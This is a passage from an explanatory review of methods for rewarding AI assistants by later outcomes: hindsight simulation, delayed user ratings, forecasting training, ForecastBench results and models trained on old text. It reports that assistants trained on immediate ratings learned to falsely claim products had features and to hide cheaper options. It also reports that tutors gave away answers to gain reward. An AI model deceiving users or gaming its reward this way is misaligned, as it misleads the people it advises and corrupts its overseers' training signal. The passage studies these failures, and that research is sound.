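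Training doesn't necessarily use raw ratings directly. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over a judgment or decision, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Users seem to favor harmful answers of this kind, but choosing the answers that a standard Anthropic preference model scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of harmful ones by much.

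### Simulating the outcome before the rating

In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge a conversation. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as buying a television. A language model then simulates the result, for example whether the television has the feature the user needed.

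The method replaces the user's foresight value with a hindsight value:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big].$$

Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and s is the relevant facts, such as which televisions have 8K resolution. U(s, z) is how well things should go for a user who acts on z when the facts are s. The foresight value takes the facts from the user's beliefs, b, which the assistant has just influenced, while the hindsight value takes them from the simulator, P_W, which does not depend on the conversation. The user's decision depends on the conversation in both cases.

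For example, suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The assistant can admit that nothing fits, or falsely say that option B has 8K. If it says option B has 8K, the shopper is 95% sure that this is true and buys it. The simulator assigns option B a 20% chance of having 8K.

| | Foresight value | Hindsight value | True value |
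|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer, no purchase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False answer, shopper buys B | 0.90 | −0.60 | −1 |

An immediate rating favours the lie, and a rating after the simulated outcome favours the truth.

### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested this on three tasks in which an assistant advised a user on shopping, choosing a restaurant or choosing an online course. Each task had ten categories, such as televisions and laptops for shopping. In each case, the user had one firm requirement and three options to choose from. Every option had a price and eight features, each of which was present, absent or unspecified. The assistant could see all of this, but the user had to ask for it.

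The researchers measured utility by what the user ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scored 1 and buying the second scored 0.77.

The assistants were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, the simulator and the rater. For each task, it compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 training examples and 1,000 validation examples, and the researchers kept another 1,200 cases for testing. They trained some assistants with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model, and others with DPO, which learns directly from the compared pairs. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping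 task, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, ratings after simulated outcomes | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, ratings after simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, the assistants learned to claim that products had features they lacked. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of users bought something unsuitable, the only result that scores below zero, and would have done better to buy nothing. With simulated outcomes, utility rose to 0.18, out of a maximum of 1. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern. After training only on shopping, the hindsight assistant was also more truthful on general tests. On one set of tests for made-up information, its average accuracy was 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the assistant trained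 on immediate ratings and 0.44 for the original model.

The simulated users might have been unusually gullible, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each received a requirement, asked an assistant about the products and decided whether to buy. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with simulated outcomes. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after buyers learned whether the product was suitable.

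| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the paper's best evidence that immediate ratings can fail. People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the result, although one was leading most of its users into decisions they would regret.

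The evidence that the language model rates conversations as people do is weaker. Its choice between two shops matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, but with so few scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be only about 75%.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue mainly that simulated outcomes help even when the simulator makes mistakes, because the assistant's words can't influence those outcomes. In the television example, the simulator wrongly gave option B a 20% chance of having 8K, but the hindsight value was still higher for the honest answer. This would be true for any estimate below 50%, and the assistant can't raise the estimate by sounding confident.

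An experiment supports the claim. When the researchers used the assistant's own, weaker model as the simulator, utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, compared with −0.71 for immediate ratings. Their theorem is less relevant than it might seem. It assumes that the rater sees the first N steps of what follows and limits the error from missing the rest to at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

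where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. This is an argument for showing raters more of the future, and it doesn't cover a simulator that gets the future wrong.

The assistant can't change the simulator's errors, but it can still benefit from them by influencing what the user decides. Suppose a simulator predicts that 5% of borrowers will default on a loan whose interest rate follows the market and 7% will default on a fixed-rate loan. Interest rates then jump, and the actual default rates are 15% and 7%. Training teaches the assistant to recommend the market-rate loan, which turned out to be riskier, because simulated borrowers did better with it. The assistant can do this without lying, and more simulated conversations would only strengthen this tendency. As with the surrogate index, an error that affected both choices equally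 would do no harm.

If the simulator has the same cutoff as the assistant, it has no data on the jump. By the two-worlds argument, it would produce the same outcomes even if interest rates were about to fall. Simulated hindsight then removes the distortion caused by the assistant's words but adds no information about what happens after the cutoff. The outcomes are predictions, even though the rater sees them as results. A simulator with newer data could add information, but only about causes that appear in those data.

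It also matters which outcomes raters see. In one test case, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks the user wanted, at $770 and $950. The assistant trained with simulated outcomes said that only the $950 one had them. The user bought it, found that it had adjustable racks and had no reason to complain. In most experiments, raters learned only about the product the user had bought, so training did little to discourage the assistant from hiding a cheaper one. Showing raters full information about every option brought satisfaction and utility closer together.

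In all three tasks, the answer was already in a table when the user asked. The experiments therefore show that simulation can correct for facts that the assistant hides, which is easier than predicting what will happen. No table contains the outcome of a career change or of months of emotional reliance on a chatbot, because that outcome depends on many later events and conversations, and the person's wishes may also change. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages.

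### Asking again later

Real outcomes can supply what a simulator lacks, but someone has to collect them. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again after a related event. It detects the event from an email that shares the conversation's topic and many of its words, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

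Trust changed in 40 of the 71 cases and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned it had been repealed. The statistics are weak. Trust was the only one of five measures that changed significantly (p = 0.045), and if the measures were independent, at least one would reach that p-value by chance about a fifth of the time. Most of the conversations were about homework, and the study had no comparison group of people who rated conversations again without having experienced a related event. The extension collects later ratings but doesn't train a model on them.

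Later ratings still depend on what users notice, but randomised trials with a comparison group can measure effects that users may not notice. In the largest of these trials, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships and the rest about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice. Right after the conversation, the well-being of those who had discussed a personal matter was slightly lower than that of the hobby group, but the difference had vanished by the follow-up. A developer who trained on well-being at the end of the conversation would have favoured talk about hobbies, even though it had no lasting advantage.

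People who followed the advice did report higher well-being than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who were ready to change something in their lives were more likely to follow advice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar problem in a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues. Heavier users had worse outcomes, but the randomly assigned kinds of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may have been a symptom of their difficulties.

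Some benefits do last for weeks. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people thought about a breakup. Among the 173 people who answered a month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 points in the control group. The chatbot group's advantage was smaller than it had been after seven days, and the one-month analysis was exploratory.

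### Training for an exam months away

The later results of teaching are easier to measure than those of most personal advice, because students can take an exam. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same chatbot tutor. A random half got practice problems in a fixed order, and an algorithm chose the problems for the others.

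The algorithm estimates each student's starting level, learning speed and highest attainable level from their attempts and their conversations with the tutor. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems, gives the student the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted result, and repeats the process. The researchers had calibrated these predictions in a pilot study the previous summer. Among the 770 students in the analysis, the algorithm's group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI help. So planning on simulated outcomes can produce a real benefit months later, at least when the simulator is based on similar students. The researchers used the exam to evaluate the algorithm, not to train it, and the algorithm did not control the chatbot's answers.

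*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains the tutor itself, using a simulated student's test result as the reward. An earlier system by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the simulated student on the same problem with the conversation still visible, so the easiest way for the tutor to earn reward was to give away the answer. The newer system hides the conversation and tests the student on a similar problem. It also needs separate rules against giving the answer, because rewarding learning alone did not eliminate that behavior. Training can also remove teaching methods whose benefits appear only after the episode ends.

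None of these studies trained a chat model on what happened to its users weeks later. *Position* (2026), a paper on chatbots and well-being, explains that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and find them hard to turn into frequent training signals. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call for using such measurements in training but don't report a system that does.

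One obstacle is the amount of data needed. A person's well-being next month depends on much more than one conversation, so a single outcome is weak evidence about a single answer. A simple comparison of two versions of a tutor would need about 700 students per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the one in Taipei. This would produce one comparison after five months, whereas Liang and colleagues used 10,000 simulated comparisons for each task.

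The assistants also change while researchers wait. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in 2024, during which the team had to retrain one of its models. Luettgau and colleagues tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and published their results in November 2025, seven months after OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update.

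## Predicting events after the cutoff

A simulated outcome is only as accurate as the prediction behind it. Past data can't determine what will happen, as the two-worlds argument shows, but they can indicate that some later events are far more likely than others. To measure how well a language model can predict such events, researchers ask it for the probabilities of events whose outcomes it can't have seen, then compare its answers with what happened.

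### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score,

$$(p-y)^2,$$

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates and a 30% chance that an airline's pilots will strike. The bank cuts rates and the pilots don't strike, so the scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, an average of 0.065. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

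The score rewards honest answers. If q is the event's true probability given what the forecaster knows, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero only when p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". The second term is uncertainty that no answer can remove. For an event with a 70% chance, an answer of 70% scores 0.21 on average and an answer of 100% scores 0.30. The best possible average on such questions is 0.21, while 0.05 may be easy on others, so scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

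### Training on resolved events

Developers can also use a proper score as a reward. They choose a past date after the model's training cutoff, then give the model a question and only the documents published by that date. The model answers with a probability. The developers already know the outcome, so they can calculate the reward immediately.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this with 5,120 yes-or-no questions that a program generated from news articles. The forecast dates ran from July 2024 to January 2025, and the events resolved days to weeks later. A separate language model looked up the answers. For each question, the model in training, Qwen3-32B, wrote four lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. The reward was also a proper score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

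Training then compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the four attempts give 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22, with an average of −0.81, so the update makes the reasoning behind the last two more likely. Training can reward a lucky guess on a single event, but luck tends to average out over thousands of events.

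The researchers tested the model on questions asked from February 2025 onwards, some generated in the same way and some written by people on the forecasting site Metaculus. These are average Brier scores:

| | 293 Metaculus questions | 500 generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-32B before this training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-235B, a model seven times as large | 0.211 | 0.226 |
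| Qwen3-32B after this training | 0.179 | 0.198 |

Before training, the model's forecasts were barely more useful than always answering 50%. Much of the improvement from training came from more realistic probabilities. On the Metaculus questions, the average gap between the stated probability and how often the events actually happened fell from 22 percentage points to 10.

When a model trains on yes-or-no questions, bad reasoning still reaches the right answer about half the time. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, therefore used questions whose answer is a name or a place, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister. Their program drafted 745,000 questions from about 248,000 news articles and kept 52,183. They trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The model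 gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right.

Their version of the Brier score, in which higher is better, gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If the model's best guess on a hard question has a 5% chance of being right, giving that guess with 5% confidence scores only 0.0025 on average. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0, which is almost as good, and a model trained on this score alone did that about 40% of the time. When the researchers added a full point for each right answer, that share fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose.

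On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B and answered more questions correctly than Qwen3-235B, though both models are many times larger. Training also made its probabilities better calibrated on general tests of science and factual knowledge. It seems to have learned to judge its own uncertainty better, and that skill is more likely to last than knowledge of particular events.

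### Agents that look for their own evidence

In both of these projects, a separate program chose the documents the model received. Two papers from October 2026 instead train agents to search for evidence themselves. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract works as the crowd's probability for the event. The agent forecast each event on several dates, so one outcome could serve as the label for about four forecasts. For each forecast, the agent could search only the news archived by that date.

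Their Brier score adds up the errors for every possible answer, so it gives higher numbers than the version above. On test events from March to May 2026, giving every answer equal probability scored 0.771. The agent scored 0.731 before training and 0.626 after it, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. The crowd was clearly more accurate. Training on one date per event instead of several gave 0.668. Using several dates lowered the score by 0.072 for forecasts more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 in the last three days.

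The trained agent could have improved by finding better articles or by drawing better conclusions from them. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues gave the same sets of articles to different models. Reading the trained agent's articles instead of the untrained agent's improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained agent beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

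Ye and colleagues also found a problem with a common training method, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the agent's answers are all close to 80%. If the event happens, the Brier rewards for these answers differ little. If it doesn't, the rewards differ about four times as much. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference and gives too much weight to the more likely outcome. Training then pulls the answers towards 94%, according to the paper's formula. In their experiments, the division made probabilities too extreme and worsened the scores, while the share of right answers stayed about the same.

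Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller agent, based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 Polymarket questions that resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast date. They hid the market price from the agent and kept only questions on which the price had been between 10% and 90%. These are Brier scores on later questions:

| | All 265 questions | 104 questions priced at 30% to 70% |
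|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Trained agent | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |

Afifi and colleagues trained an agent that finished ahead of every larger model they tested, at about 5% of the cost, and they emphasise this result. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was tiny, though, and forecasting 50% on every question would have beaten both. The training did make the agent more reliable. It answered nearly every question, up from 79%, and the gap between its probabilities and how often the events happened shrank by about a third.

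### Why short questions dominate

Every reward in these experiments comes from an event that resolved before training ended. When the finished model predicts later events, it relies on the forecasting habits it learned from those outcomes. The tests suggest that these habits keep working for at least a few months.

These results are much weaker evidence about forecasting years ahead. The limit Carlsmith described for a six-month training run applies here too. If a model's original data end in December 2025 and its forecasting training takes place in December 2026, that training can't reward forecasts that look more than 12 months past the end of the data. A seven-year forecast from the same starting point can't be scored until the end of 2032.

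Collecting only questions that have already resolved also biases the sample. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can usually resolve in 2026 only if the answer is yes, so a set of long-term questions collected this way will contain too many "yes" answers. Similarly, a lender who looks only at resolved loans will see too many defaults.

### How backtests leak the future

Training or testing a model on past events requires hiding everything that came later, which is difficult. Chandak and colleagues avoided search engines because limiting results by date doesn't remove all later information. A newspaper may revise an article after the date it carries, and a search engine may rank an old page higher because of later events. They instead used fixed monthly copies of news sites and gave the model only articles from at least a month before each question resolved.

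A forecasting question can contain its own answer. Over 40% of the questions the researchers' program had selected included the exact words of the answer. When the researchers trained a model on questions without removing these leaks, its forecasts got worse, probably because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

The choice of questions leaks information more subtly. Chandak and colleagues wrote each question from an article that already reported the result. A question about who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 suggests that somebody will be, which a forecaster in June might not have expected. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by generating each question from news published before the forecast date. But they split the data by forecast date, with training questions up to 30 January and test questions from 1 February. Some training events took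 weeks to resolve, so training probably used some outcomes from February, after the test period had begun.

Strict filters can cause the opposite error by withholding current news that a live forecaster would have. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after the forecast, and had a language model check every remaining page. In one of their examples, the agent had to judge in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected both pages the agent tried to open, and the agent wrote in its notes as if the 2024 election had not yet happened.

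The model's parameters can also contain the answer, because its effective cutoff may differ from the stated one. A live benchmark avoids all of these leaks because its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, but the forecasts can't be scored until the answers are known.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are often about one-off events. The institute's earlier report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best AI and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

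It happened sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for a difference was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In a preliminary ranking that uses only data-series questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

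A high p-value means only that the data don't show a difference; there may still be one. The people and the newest systems also answered entirely different questions, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions that have resolved for them, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220. Each adjusted score measures how far a forecaster beat the market of its own time. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, the newer systems had the harder task.

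Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections deserve attention. The human forecasts date from July 2024, when the participants worked largely alone and updated little, although research has found that teams forecast better. Some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, look more like data-series questions. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, so it may have been mostly copying them.

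*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the copying problem using 423,396 forecasts. The results below use ForecastBench's index for market questions, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50.

| | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
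| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The benchmark's basic models did little better than always forecasting 50% when their prompts left out the market price. Even when the prompts included it, the models did worse than if they had copied it. Of the 527 entries tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. That comparison is slightly too strict, because the price in the prompts was ten days older and a little less accurate than the one used for scoring.

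Copying market prices doesn't by itself explain away the parity result, because the superforecasters saw the prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Cassi and the superforecasters are the two entries with the best evidence of adding information to the market price. After correcting for 527 tests, Dominus found that neither lead over the market was conclusive, but argued that both deserve a separate test because other people had already singled them out. That argument is stronger for the superforecasters, because the institute singled out Cassi for topping the ranking, which depends partly on luck.

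The market questions are therefore good evidence that the best AI systems and the best people improve on a market price by similarly small amounts. They are weaker evidence about questions that no market covers. AI does at least as well on the data-series questions, which have no crowd forecast to copy, but those questions involve looking up figures and calculating past frequencies, which suits AI particularly well.

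The Forecasting Research Institute had itself warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time, and announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Metaculus already avoids part of this problem, because people and AI systems there forecast the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

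De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026. So on ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems now perform about as well as the best people. However, these systems have access to current news, and Good Judgment notes that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. The results show how well AI can use current information to predict events weeks or months ahead, which is a different task from predicting events years after a training cutoff.

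*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. These forecasts matter for advice because, for example, a borrower choosing between two loans wants to know what would happen under each. They are hard to score because only one of the conditions comes true. Good scores on ordinary questions don't show that a model can predict the effects of a choice.

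### Language models from the past

Researchers can study long-range prediction without waiting for the outcomes if they use a model whose training data end a century ago, because the events that followed are already known. Several groups have trained models entirely on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1931, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes one trained on classical Chinese.

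| | TypewriterLM | Talkie-1930 | Lüshi-1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended cutoff | 1913 | 1930 | 1840 |
| Parameters | 7.24 billion | 13 billion | 0.98 billion |
| Text | 54 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens | 1.28 billion characters |
| Example of a leak | US Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Division of Germany | Notes by an editor of 1924 |

Choosing books by date does not keep out all modern text, because scanned books contain later library stamps, introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues removed as many of these as they could. Modern knowledge can also enter during the later stage of training that teaches a model to answer questions, since developers usually use modern examples. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues used examples for TypewriterLM in which every answer contains only words from a pre-1913 source, apart from a short list of grammatical words. Talkie's developers took their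 first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Claude judge the model's answers, which they acknowledge gives it some modern habits.

The Chinese books had no publication dates, so Liu first dated each one by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. Under this rule, the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, was mistaken for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection held little from after 1644, apart from some stray modern works. When Liu gave the model the list of emperors' reigns up to the one current in 1840, it added the next reign, which began after that year. Liu then used a modern language model to date the books again and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or scholars. A search for other signs of a later date still found at least four books that seem to be from after 1840.

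### Surprise after the cutoff

Researchers usually check such a model by measuring its surprise, which is its loss on descriptions of dated events, averaged over the length of the text. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM's surprise began to rise for events shortly before 1913 and stayed higher for later ones, while a modern model's stayed roughly level. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for Talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. The rise was steepest for events in the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

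Descriptions of some periods are harder for any model to predict, so Liu divided the old model's surprise by a modern model's, which serves the same purpose as excess loss. The test text was a set of court histories compiled after 1840. The ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820 (95% interval 1.33 to 1.44). The same comparison among general-purpose modern models gave about 1.00.

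The rise was gradual, however, and began well before 1840. The old model's surprise was 0.88 times the modern model's for events of the 1770s, 1.04 times for the 1820s and 1.20 times for the 1840s. The collection also contains less text from the years just before the intended cutoff, because the court records that supply much of its later text stop in 1820. When Liu trained smaller models with and without later court records, their results diverged from the 1820s onwards, and adding the records lowered the before-and-after figure from 1.33 to 1.16. Surprise therefore measures how well the training text covers a period, and it can miss small amounts of text from after the cutoff. None of Liu's tests on the model revealed the late material that the search had found in its training books.

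Asking a model about events after its cutoff can reveal a leak only if the model retains what it was trained on. The best version of TypewriterLM gave a correct account and year for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. The 0.1% is weak evidence against leaks, because a model that retains little of its pre-1913 training text would also retain little of any leaked text. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, including one about the Civil Rights Act, to long-running series that the library had dated by their first volume.

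A model's surprise at descriptions of later events doesn't measure how well it predicted those events. A model trained on text up to 1930 would assign a low probability to a description of an event in 1960 because of the new names and words, even if it had predicted the event. A better test would check whether the model assigns higher probabilities to true descriptions of later events than to false ones in similar words.

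### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. No one could have worked out from 1911 text who would win the US presidency in 1948, but the laws of physics were the same before and after the cutoff, and some of the evidence for the theory, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, was already in print. The two-worlds argument doesn't rule out a discovery that follows from facts already in the data.

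Levine and colleagues propose similar tests with later inventions, including the helicopter and photocopying, but report no results from them. Their closest experiment used computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. They showed models trained on old text a few Python programs and asked for new ones. The models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, they gave Talkie a program that shifts each letter of a message forward five places, and it produced the program that shifts them back by changing a plus sign to a minus. This shows some grasp of reversing an operation, but the examples supplied the idea of a program.

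If one of these models failed to derive relativity, that would be little evidence that the clues were missing in 1911, because the model might just be too weak. On a hard test of school science, TypewriterLM got 27.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with about 25% for guessing. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, got 51.6%. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 866 questions about the world as writers saw it between 1831 and 1930. The models trained on old text were best at recognising authentic answers, but commercial models were better at writing their own.

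Old archives are also small and full of errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The archives also cover subjects unevenly. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text, and papers from the Royal Society only 0.13%. All of the model's training text is in English, but Einstein's early papers on relativity were in German.

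A success would also be hard to interpret. The researchers would have to show that the training text contained no later physics, and a single misdated volume could explain the result. Their questions could also reveal the answer. For example, asking whether gravity bends light points the model towards an idea that physicists in 1911 had barely begun to consider.
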